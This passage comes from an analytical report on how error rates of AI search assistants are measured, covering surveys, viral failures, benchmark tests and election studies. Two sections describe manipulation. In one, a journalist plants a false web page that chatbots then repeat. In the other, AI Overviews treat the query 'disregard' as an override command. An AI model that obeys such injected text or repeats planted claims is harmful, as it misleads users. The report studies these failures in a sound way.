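The last column gives the reverse calculation for the NP Digital survey. If each user saw n AI Overviews in the year and a share s of users noticed an error, the rate of noticed errors per Overview is 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n). Without knowing n, the survey's figure of 25.3% for s is compatible with rates that differ a hundredfold.

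Applying the formula to even a good average for n would underestimate the error rate, because some people search far more than others. Suppose half of users ask 10 questions and half ask 190. The average is still 100, but the share with at least one wrong answer drops from 39% to 33%, because most of the extra errors go to heavy users who have already had one.

Differences in use can also look like differences in quality. In Pew's survey, 59% of chatbot news users under 30 said they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, against 36% of those 65 and older. If we treat these, as a simplification, as the shares who have noticed at least one error, then a group like the older one that got twice as many answers from the same assistant would reach 1 − 0.64², or 59%. Doubled use alone would then produce the whole gap, though younger adults may well be better at spotting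 errors, or more suspicious.

The share of people who have *ever* seen an error also can't fall among the same users, however much the product improves. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read the summaries above search results. As they keep searching, more of them will have seen a bad summary.

### Trust

Pollsters ask about trust more often, and the results depend heavily on whom they ask. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025 for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 54% had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, and half of those people trusted such answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 53%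 of Americans who had come across AI summaries had at least some trust in them, though only 6% trusted them a lot. The British consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that about half of the AI users among them trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two thirds of frequent users.

Other surveys give much lower figures. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Press Gazette reported that a fifth of respondents worldwide trusted answers from AI chatbots, but only 6% did in the UK. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts trust in AI-generated news at 44% among active users. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*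 covers another YouGov survey, in which the United States ranked last of 19 markets for trust in AI search. The 6% figure for the UK may be far below the roughly half that Which? found because Which? counted only people who use AI, and people who don't trust it have less reason to use it.

These figures don't measure how often assistants make errors, since people can distrust an assistant they have never used or fully trust one after missing many of its errors. Even reports of having seen an AI answer are unreliable. In France, 29% of respondents to the 2025 Reuters Institute survey said they had seen one in the past week, although Google, as far as the institute knew, had not launched AI Overviews there. Some may have used other search engines, but others had probably mistaken an ordinary search feature for AI.

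### Rocks, glue and made-up sayings

Many people get their idea of a strange AI answer from the news. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and within weeks people were sharing screenshots of summaries that advised eating rocks and putting glue on pizza so the cheese would stick.

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained the rocks answer in a Google blog post, *AI Overviews*. Almost nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and few web pages treat the question seriously. Reid called this a "data void", a subject with little good material on the web. According to PC Gamer, the summary drew on a satirical article from The Onion that recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* quotes Reid as explaining that the satire had also appeared on a geological software site,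 where a joke about rocks is harder to recognize. Because the summary repeated the article's recommendation, a checker who compared the answer only with its source would have passed it.

The suggestion to put glue on pizza came from forum jokes. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* traces some of the strange answers to comments written as spoofs a decade earlier. A data void is a weaker explanation here because cheese sliding off pizza is a common complaint with ordinary remedies. The system probably had serious pages available and failed to recognize the joke.

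In 2025 users found that they could create a data void by searching for a made-up saying. YouGov mentions that Google's AI was ridiculed for inventing idioms and folk sayings based on people's searches. For example, a user might search for "never salt a borrowed canoe meaning", using a phrase invented for this report. No page explains the phrase, but thousands of pages explain real sayings, and the wording of the query implies that this is another. A model that treats the phrase as real can produce an explanation in the usual style, perhaps a warning against meddling with other people's property. The rocks answer repeated a bad page, but this explanation would have no source page, so it would be a hallucination even in Caulfield's narrow sense. Few people would encounter this fault by accident. Those most likely to are people who have misheard a real saying, or who are learning English and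 can't tell whether a saying is real.

### One page about hot dogs

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately filled a data void to test a tip that people were manipulating AI answers by publishing articles on their own websites. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes publishing a post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a little-visited personal site. The post ranked Germain first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

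Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to Germain, according to the BBC article as reprinted in the Namibian Sun. Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as true. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke.

This case is better evidence of a cause than the rocks answer, because Germain wrote the false page himself. The championship didn't exist, so the answers must have come from that page or from something that copied it. The experiment doesn't establish how often someone with a real question gets a planted answer. Nobody was looking for technology journalists who compete at eating hot dogs, and a false page about mortgages would have to compete with thousands of others. The risk is greater for questions that people ask but few pages answer, such as whether a small local contractor is any good.

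### The "disregard" fault

The queries in these cases were odd or contrived, but on May 22, 2026, a fault affected an ordinary one. People who typed "disregard" into Google, expecting a definition, got an AI Overview that treated the word as a command. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reproduces one reply, which began with "Understood!" and a promise to ignore the previous prompt. "Remember", "forget", "start" and "finished" had the same effect, and adding the word "definition" didn't seem to help. Most other words still produced definitions.

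A language model receives both its instructions and the user's query as text, so it may treat a query consisting of a single imperative verb as an instruction. This is a likely explanation for the fault, and it fits Google's statement that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries".

The fault appeared the same week Google announced a major overhaul of search at its developer conference, and reporters connected the two. In Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the problem was unrelated to the new tools. A change to some other part of the software that week could explain both the timing and the denial, but outsiders can't check. The Logical Indian's *Google Fixed The Viral AI Search Bug Fast* reports that thousands of users had encountered the fault and that Google fixed it.

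A fault like this barely affects an annual error rate. Suppose one search in 10,000 is for an affected word, such as "disregard", and every such search returns a useless answer for three days. Averaged over the year, the fault spoils about one search in 1.2 million. Sudden faults also produce many complaints at once, so a burst of posts may reflect one bug rather than a general decline.

### Why cases don't add up to a rate

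Published cases can't establish an error rate because they don't include the total number of answers people saw. For the rocks answer, that total would be all the AI Overviews people saw in those weeks. Google did publish a rate at the time, but it was for violations of its content policy, not for wrong answers. The count of errors is also unreliable, because most real errors never became screenshots, and Google said that some widely shared screenshots showed AI Overviews that had never appeared.

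Professional checkers can have the same problem. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk, such as whether an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair window was real. It reported 39 major errors in five months, without saying how many questions it had asked. Some of the 39 entries cover the same mistake by several models, and counting each model's answer separately gives 67 errors, 60 from before Full Fact published its articles and seven from after. If it put 100 claims to all five models, 60 wrong answers would be a rate of 12%; with 1,000 claims, the rate would be 1.2%. Neither rate would apply to everyday searches, because these were all claims that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating, often about breaking news.

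Strange answers also spread more easily than dull ones. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) describes a case from late 2025, when Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. Punwasi noticed the error because he had just read the news, but someone checking a rumor might have believed the summary.

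Sam Illingworth, an academic, caught an even less conspicuous error when he asked Claude to summarize a paper on using poetry to talk about environmental change. The summary included a claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study hadn't looked at memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) says he noticed the error only because the paper was his own.

If users prefer to post strange answers, the public record of errors can be badly distorted. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assistant gives 10,000 dull wrong answers and 10 absurd ones. Users notice a fifth of the dull ones and post one in 1,000 of those. They notice all the absurd ones and post half. The public then sees two dull errors and five absurd ones, although the assistant made 1,000 times as many dull errors.

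Once a case is famous, people look for more. Tom's Guide's *Google doubles down on AI Overviews after telling users to eat rocks* quotes Google's 2024 complaint about "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". Google had an obvious interest in blaming users, but the complaint is believable, and in 2026 reporters also went looking for errors by trying one verb after another. Deliberate searching is a good way to find faults, but it also changes the mix of queries, so a question that practically nobody asked in April can be common in June.

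Attention to these failures also changes the web. During the glue affair people added more jokes to the forums, and by the afternoon of the "disregard" fault some searches for the word led to news articles about it, according to Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026). Old cases also keep circulating as if they were new. *The Rise of AI Search*, a research paper from February 2026, describes the rocks and glue answers as having "recently taken center-stage", nearly two years after they appeared.

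### Reproducing a failure

A single genuine case proves that a failure is possible, but a screenshot alone isn't enough to show that it happened. The best support is for other people to get the same result. Staff at several publications reproduced the "disregard" fault, though not reliably. One Tom's Guide reporter got it on a phone but not on a desktop, and a colleague got it on a work account but not a personal one. In a private browsing window, Engadget got the correct definition once and the faulty reply the next time.

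One failed attempt to reproduce a fault is therefore weak evidence against it. If a fault appears one time in four, a tester needs 11 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Finding the trigger also requires varying the query. Comparing the verbs that failed on May 22 with the many words that didn't pointed to commands as the problem much more clearly than repeating "disregard" any number of times could have.

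Failures also have to be reproduced quickly, because publicity leads companies to act. When reporters at Fortune (2024) searched for pizza, cheese and glue in June 2024, no AI Overview appeared. After Germain's report, Gizmodo found that Google no longer named any hot dog champion and instead described a "misinformation case". These later results don't cast doubt on the original answers. They also don't show that the weakness is gone, since a company can suppress one answer and leave other data voids open. A better check is to test a new question of the same kind, such as one about another invented contest on another obscure page.

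The product version also matters. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and some of the models were already giving corrected answers that cited Full Fact's articles. Corrections could also bring new errors. After the fact check appeared, Grok dropped a quotation falsely attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

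## Tests with questions chosen by researchers

Researchers who choose the questions know how many they asked, so they can calculate the share of answers that were bad. They can also decide in advance what counts as a fault and check every answer, including for errors that users never notice. But their questions don't reflect the everyday mix of queries. Error rates from such tests range from zero to 94%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and in the definition of a fault.

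### Trivia with an answer key

The best-known test of AI Overviews comes from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. The New York Times asked for the analysis after coming across an Oumi model that detects unsupported claims. Webb (2026) gives the company's own account in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*.

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled, each with a reference answer. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of any AI Overview, converted it to text and downloaded the passages that the overview cited. Oumi then used GPT-5 to compare the overview with the reference answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi ran the test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in early 2026,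 after Google switched to Gemini 3.

Press coverage reported 4,326 searches and the rise from 85% to 91% correct mentioned earlier. Webb's detailed breakdown covers only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews (37% of 4,326), because Oumi kept only those whose citations all pointed to specific passages that its software could find. The overviews it dropped may have been better or worse than those it kept.

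Of the 1,609 overviews, about 137 were wrong, 842 were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 630 were correct and fully supported. Webb calls only the last group, 39% of the total, "trustworthy". Of the 4,876 individual claims, 33% were unsupported. Overviews averaged about three claims each, so if each claim had an independent 67% chance of being supported, only 30% of overviews would have been fully supported. The actual share was at least 39%, so the unsupported claims were somewhat concentrated in certain overviews.

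GPT-5 marked an overview "correct" if the requested fact was right, without checking the other statements. An overview that gave the right year for the opening of the Millbrook pool would pass even if it gave the wrong hours. The share of overviews containing a false statement could therefore be well above 9%.

An overview rated "unsupported" may still be backed up by the page it cites. Oumi assumed that Gemini had worked from the cited passages, the page titles and the web addresses. Webb concedes that Google may also use other text from the same pages, or sources that it doesn't show. If the supporting text came two paragraphs after the cited passage, the claim would count as unsupported, although a user who opened the page could confirm it. The 842 overviews must include some of these cases, but nobody knows how many.

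To compare the two models on the same questions, Webb used the 158 for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations from both. Wrong answers fell from 11% (about 17) to 6% (about 9). If these were two separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported also fell, from 52% (about 82) to 38% (about 60). That drop is much harder to explain by chance, though Gemini 3 may have drawn on more text outside the cited passages. The press figures of 85% and 91% come from far more questions, but not necessarily the same ones for both models, since Google doesn't show an overview for every search.

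### Objections to the Oumi test

A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers. Google prefers its own verified version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by at most about three percentage points, and leaves readers to decide whether Oumi should have used Google's dataset to test a Google product.

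That reply is weaker than it looks. The error rate here is only 9%, so three points is a third of it. The scores Webb cites also come from public benchmark tables, not from AI Overviews. Oumi could have answered the objection by recounting its results on the questions that appear in both sets. If those made up a quarter of the 1,609, the recount would have covered about 400 overviews. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a company's own test set, but a wrong reference answer is still wrong if the company is the one that points it out.

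Other critics, including people commenting on the Times article, asked how one AI model could reliably grade another. Webb answers that every measurement has some error, and that a hand check can estimate how much. That is right in principle, but the hand check was small. A person reviewed HallOumi's verdicts on 25 correct overviews and found no false positives (presumably supported claims flagged as unsupported) and about 3% false negatives. At three claims each, 25 overviews contain about 75 claims, of which perhaps 50 were supported. By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 50 claims is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 6%. At that rate, an overview with three supported claims would have a 17% chance of failing by mistake.

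Webb gives no such figures for the model that judged correctness and calls it GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. But comparing an overview with a short reference answer is easier than judging support, so grader error probably affects the 9% less than the 39%.

Google's remaining objection was that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb's point about similar scores doesn't address this. Google's own alternative has the same problem, because it is a cleaned-up quarter of SimpleQA. Every SimpleQA question has a known answer. None asks whether a rash looks serious, which stroller to buy or what a made-up saying means, and the questions rarely involve the kind of data void behind the rocks answer.

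It is unclear whether the test overstates or understates the everyday error rate. The questions are difficult, which should raise the measured rate, but they are also clearly worded and certain to have an answer, which should lower it. The set is also public, so its answers may appear on pages that Google retrieves, which would lower the rate further. The 9% is a fair estimate for hard trivia in early 2026, but multiplying it by the number of Google searches would not give the number of wrong answers per hour.

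### How the definition moves the rate

An answer key works only for questions with a short, settled answer. For news questions, someone has to read and judge the whole reply, so the result depends on what that person is looking for.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is among the largest tests of this kind. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Audiences had asked these questions, which included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context, rating each point as no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". Answers to the broadcasters' additional questions on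 local subjects brought the total to more than 3,000.

| Fault counted | Share of the 2,709 answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| Significant lack of context | 14% |
| Significant confusion of opinion and fact | 6% |

Every row covers the same answers and graders. EBU's summary page leads with "almost half", a suitable figure for judging how well assistants handle journalism. The 20% is a better measure of how often the answers were false, although it includes altered or misattributed quotations as well as wrong facts.

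The definition also changes which assistant looks worst. Gemini had at least one significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. But all four had similar rates of accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%. Nearly all of Gemini's extra faults concerned sourcing, which was a problem in 72% of its answers, three times the rate for ChatGPT.

The test itself may have caused some of those sourcing problems. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", naming the broadcaster that was asking. Few ordinary users begin a question that way. In 54% of its answers, Gemini attributed information to a broadcaster with a phrase like "according to Radio France" but linked to a different source or gave no link. EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the request, following it in its wording but not in its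 links. If Gemini's rate of sourcing problems had matched ChatGPT's 24%, the overall rate would have been about 20% instead of 31%. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct links at all, which is a fault in a search product however the question is worded.

The overall 45% also gives each assistant equal weight, although people don't use them equally. Without Gemini it falls to about 35%.

The choice of questions mattered at least as much as the choice of assistant. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had most trouble with stories that were still changing, detailed figures and contested judgments. The 2,709 answers covered only 30 questions, and a different 30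 could have raised or lowered the rate substantially.

Several of the errors would strike any reader as odd. When asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on April 21, 2025. It also answered a question about bird flu by describing a vaccine trial as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. When two broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station after a planned stay of eight days. Someone who had followed that story would notice the error at once, but almost anyone could miss the outdated names of ministers in other answers.

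The rate can also depend on who grades the answers. DW, the German international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its questions, and significant accuracy issues in 29%. For the BBC, the figures were 37% and 25%. The assistants may have done worse on DW's questions because of the sources they were asked to use, or DW's journalists may have graded more strictly. To separate these explanations, both newsrooms would have to grade the same answers. All the broadcasters have a stake in the result, since the report calls for regulators to act and for publishers to get more control over their content.

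The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own figures give some idea of the trend. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. The fall in accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. Both rounds are old by late 2026. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash.

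The gap between definitions was even wider in a test by a company called Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. More than half of the answers therefore failed only because of bias or choice of sources. Those may be serious faults, but a reader who sees only "90% failed" will probably assume the answers were false.

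### Finding an article from an excerpt

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and chose one excerpt from each article by hand. They gave each excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries. They checked by hand whether the article, publisher and link were right. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

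People seldom search this way. Someone who has a passage from a news article usually has the article as well, or wants to know whether the passage is true. The task also suits an ordinary search engine, which can look for an exact phrase, and the researchers used only excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results. An AI search assistant that rewrites the query can lose the wording that identifies the article. Failure on this task is therefore weak evidence about how assistants handle questions like the one about the pool.

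Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect pages for a search index. The researchers expected the tools to decline to answer about those articles, but most tools rarely did. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signaled doubt only 15 times. Grok 3 produced 154 links that led to error pages. These findings are useful to publishers who want to know whether they will get credit, and they show that the tools of early 2025 tended to guess when they could not identify an article. Columbia Journalism Review acknowledged that the design may not reflect typical use, that it tried each excerpt only once in each tool, and that a repeat would probably give different outputs.

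The 60% figure was still being quoted after the products it described had been replaced. In May 2026, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* cited it, noted that it was more than a year old, and added, "They have not improved." Its evidence was a summary of a newer study of news questions, which did not repeat the Tow Center's task. Two tests with different questions and different faults can't show whether the products got better or worse. When the BBC and Oumi repeated tests on roughly the same terms, the error rates fell.

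Part of the figure's appeal is probably that it is easy to quote without describing the task. "Wrong more than 60% of the time" fits in a headline, but it omits that the assistants were asked for the source of a pasted excerpt. The percentage also depends on what counts as wrong. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT was completely wrong on 57% of the excerpts, while the 134 misidentified articles come to 67%, so the 67% presumably includes answers that were only partly wrong.

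### Questions about voting

Questions about how to vote are closer to everyday use. Many people ask them, official sources have the answers, and a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote. They are also harder to answer than they seem, because rules vary by state and often by county, and change between elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, gives this as a reason for testing six leading models state by state. For each state, ISD used 15 generic prompts and five adversarial ones meant to draw out bad answers.

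Adversarial prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but they can distort an average. Suppose a model fails on 5% of generic prompts and 25% of adversarial ones. If a test has three generic prompts for every adversarial one, the combined failure rate is 10%, twice the rate for a voter asking an ordinary question.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took its questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions, which are much closer to real searches (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Its researchers asked seven products, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, about 63 close races in the American midterm elections and collected 151,872 answers.

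In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. These included the 5.9% of answers that the researchers judged could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim.

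Error rates varied widely by product. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, according to Gardner. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the other four would have averaged about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% is therefore probably too high for voters who use one of those four, and it is much too low for voters who use Claude.

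Autocomplete suggestions are better than questions that researchers make up, because they reflect what people type. But they aren't a sample of searches, since a suggestion that a million people use counts the same as one that a thousand use unless the researchers weight them. People also type short phrases into Google's search box but often write to a chatbot in full sentences, with details about their own situation, so the wording of autocomplete suggestions is better for testing AI Overviews than for testing Claude.

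The share of faulty answers also depends on whether unanswered questions are counted in the total. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An assistant that declines to answer can't state a wrong deadline, so if these cases are counted, refusing more often lowers the error rate.

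Omissions have a similar effect. CyberScoop reports that in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rates of two models had dropped to zero, but ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 88.9% of the time when asked about current primary races for governor. A voter given five of eight names has read nothing false, but may never learn that the other three are running. Counting omissions also raised the rate in another study. Nearly a third of its voting answers were incomplete or outdated, according to *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026).

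Companies can also change a product during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI answers that began with 497 responses in September and October 2025. Around February 2, 2026, Google started replacing some written summaries with plain lists of links, apparently more often for election queries than for others. Because a list of links has no sentences that could be wrong, this change would lower the measured error rate without giving anyone a better answer. When the researchers asked Google's AI why its output had changed, its reply mentioned reducing hallucinations and making AI search easier to earn money from. That is weak evidence of Google's reasons, since a language model has no special access to information about its maker's business decisions.

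### The developer interface

For part of its midterm study, the nonprofit sent questions through a developer interface, which lets a program query a model directly instead of through the website or app. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive as a result. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft, whose Copilot also did badly, said it had since improved its election answers.

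Companies have raised this objection for years. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta had called an earlier test of voting questions "meaningless" because it didn't mirror what chatbot users see. In 2026, OpenAI complained about Full Fact's use of its developer interface.

The objection is partly right, because a consumer product can add its own instructions, search the web by default and show notices that point voters to official sites. A tester who uses the developer interface may have to switch on search separately. Without search, the model will answer from its training data, even about a deadline that changed this year. The website or app is the right thing to test for an estimate of what ordinary users see.

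But different interfaces don't necessarily give different answers. Anthropic said that safeguards *may* have been inactive, and it's unclear whether they would have prevented the errors. The nonprofit was right to check the web version, but whether that check settles the matter depends on the numbers behind "comparable". If the web version also got about a third of the same questions wrong, the interface didn't affect the result, but if it got a fifth wrong, the published figure was much too high for ordinary users. The easiest way to avoid the dispute is to put the same questions to both versions on the same day and publish both error rates.

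### Asking the same question every day

In most of these tests, each product gets each question only once per round. Full Fact, the British charity whose checks of viral claims were discussed earlier, has a separate project in which it asks the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the project's first ten weeks. The charity's staff graded several leading chatbots by hand on 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency over time and across wordings, and balance on civic questions.

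The chatbots gave reliable answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. Their faults were mostly harder to notice. Some presented an old figure or policy as current. Several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. A test that asked each question once would probably have missed that last failure, even though it is the most obvious kind of unusual answer.

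Asking the same questions every day shows whether an assistant keeps getting the same ones wrong, which an error rate alone does not. Suppose two assistants each get two of the 22 questions wrong per day, on average, an error rate of 9%. One gets the same two wrong every day, while the other gets each question wrong on about one day in 11. They call for different precautions, because asking again the next day will usually expose an error by the second assistant but never one by the first.

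Repetition improves an estimate of the everyday error rate much less. Asking 22 questions daily for 70 days gives 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but to only 22 questions. If ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question, is 0.5, the formula for effective sample size used earlier for conversations gives 1,540 / (1 + 69 × 0.5), or about 43 independent answers. Asking the same questions for ten more weeks would barely increase that number, whereas asking 22 new questions for those ten weeks would roughly double it.

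If an assistant answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, the difference may come from chance in how the model picks its words, or from a change to the software or the web. Asking each question several times within an hour would show how much of the variation is random. If the replies agree within each day but differ between days, the software or the web has probably changed.

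### The main rates side by side

The rates below come from different questions, products and dates, so the table can't rank the assistants or show a trend.

| Study | Source of the questions | Fault counted | Grader | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, early 2026 (Webb) | SimpleQA trivia | Wrong on the fact asked for | GPT-5 | 9% |
| Oumi, early 2026 (Webb) | SimpleQA trivia | Wrong, or any claim unsupported by the cited passages | GPT-5 and HallOumi++ | 61% |
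| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | 30 news questions from audiences | Significant accuracy issue | Journalists | 20% |
| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | 30 news questions from audiences | Any significant issue | Journalists | 45% |
| Tow Center, early 2025 (Columbia Journalism Review) | Excerpts from 200 news articles | Wrong article, publisher or link | Researchers | Over 60% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 (Gardner) | Google autocomplete, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | Researchers | 13.9% |
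| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 (Gardner) | Google autocomplete, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | Researchers | 5.9% |

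## Measurements on the queries people type

Several research groups have studied AI search assistants using queries that people typed. Tests on trivia or news questions don't establish the everyday error rate, because nobody knows how closely those questions match what people ask. Google doesn't publish a random sample of its searches, so outsiders use lists of trending searches, search logs that a company has released, or volunteers' browsing records.

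### Where outsiders get real queries

Google's Trending Now page lists a search as surging when the number of people making it climbs well above Google's prediction. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) saved these lists daily for just over a year and collected 7.6 million surges from 125 countries. Half of the surges lasted 3.3 hours or less. The researchers also sorted the top 50 trends in each of 20 countries by hand, and in most of them 50 to 80% of the trends were about sport.

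A search that people make at a steady rate never gets onto such a list, however common it is. Expectant parents search constantly, but Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, report that baby care and pregnancy account for only 0.05% of the archived surges. The lists can also miss questions asked after a surge ends. Hulk Hogan's name trended in 115 countries in the year of his death, but the Toronto analyst who got the false answer about it asked months afterwards, when the surge was probably long over. Google Trends, the related tool for looking up a chosen term, doesn't fill the gap. It leaves out searches made by very few people and shows low-volume terms as zero, according to *A Large-Scale Dataset of Search Interests Related to Disease X* (2023).

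Released logs are better for studying what people search for year after year. ORCAS, the one researchers use most in this area, contains 10.4 million distinct queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Before releasing it, Microsoft removed offensive queries and applied k-anonymity, a privacy rule that keeps a query only if at least k people typed it. The rule protects people whose rare queries could identify them, such as someone who searches for their own name and a diagnosis. It also removes harmless rare queries, such as "is the Millbrook pool open on Labor Day", if fewer than k people typed them. ORCAS dates from 2020, so it can't contain questions about anything newer. It also lists each query only once, so a query that millions of people typed counts the same as one that barely passed the privacy rule.

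Volunteers' browsing records include rare queries, but panels are small, people who know that software is watching may avoid embarrassing searches, and researchers can't publish the raw queries. A browsing history also normally stores the address of a results page, not the AI answer on it. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension, built for laboratory studies, that also saves the AI summary a participant saw.

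The rare queries missing from a log could change the overall error rate a great deal. Suppose a log represents 85% of all searches and 5% of the answers to its queries are wrong. If 20% of the answers to the remaining searches are wrong, the overall error rate is 7.25%. Without an estimate for those searches, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.25% (if every answer to them is right) to 19.25% (if every one is wrong). It is probably above 5%, since rare questions are more likely to fall into a data void.

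### Trending queries, checked claim by claim

Xu and colleagues used trending queries for the most detailed study of AI Overviews so far. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their software exported the American trending searches in 19 categories and typed each one into Google from a data center in northern Virginia. It opened a fresh browser profile for each search so that earlier searches could not influence the results. Whenever an AI Overview appeared, the software saved its full text and links, and later downloaded the cited pages.

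The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews, an activation rate of 13.7%. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word, but for only 9.5% of the others. The rate was 3.4% for two-word queries and 58.1% for queries of six or more words.

Just over half of the queries (51.4%) concerned sport, and overviews appeared on 9.8% of these and 17.8% of the rest. Only 278 queries were about health, and fewer than 8% of all queries were questions. If half had been questions, and the rate for each type had not changed, overviews would have appeared on about 37% of searches.

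Many queries trended on several days, so the researchers could compare the results from one appearance to the next. In 96% of these comparisons, Google either showed an overview on both days or on neither. When it showed one on both days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and on average 16% of all the pages cited on either day were cited on both. Some of this change is expected, since trending topics are often events in progress. Because wording and sources change so often, a change in either is not a sign of an unusual answer.

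To check the content, the researchers used the language model Grok 4.1 Fast to split each overview into single factual claims. The model then compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

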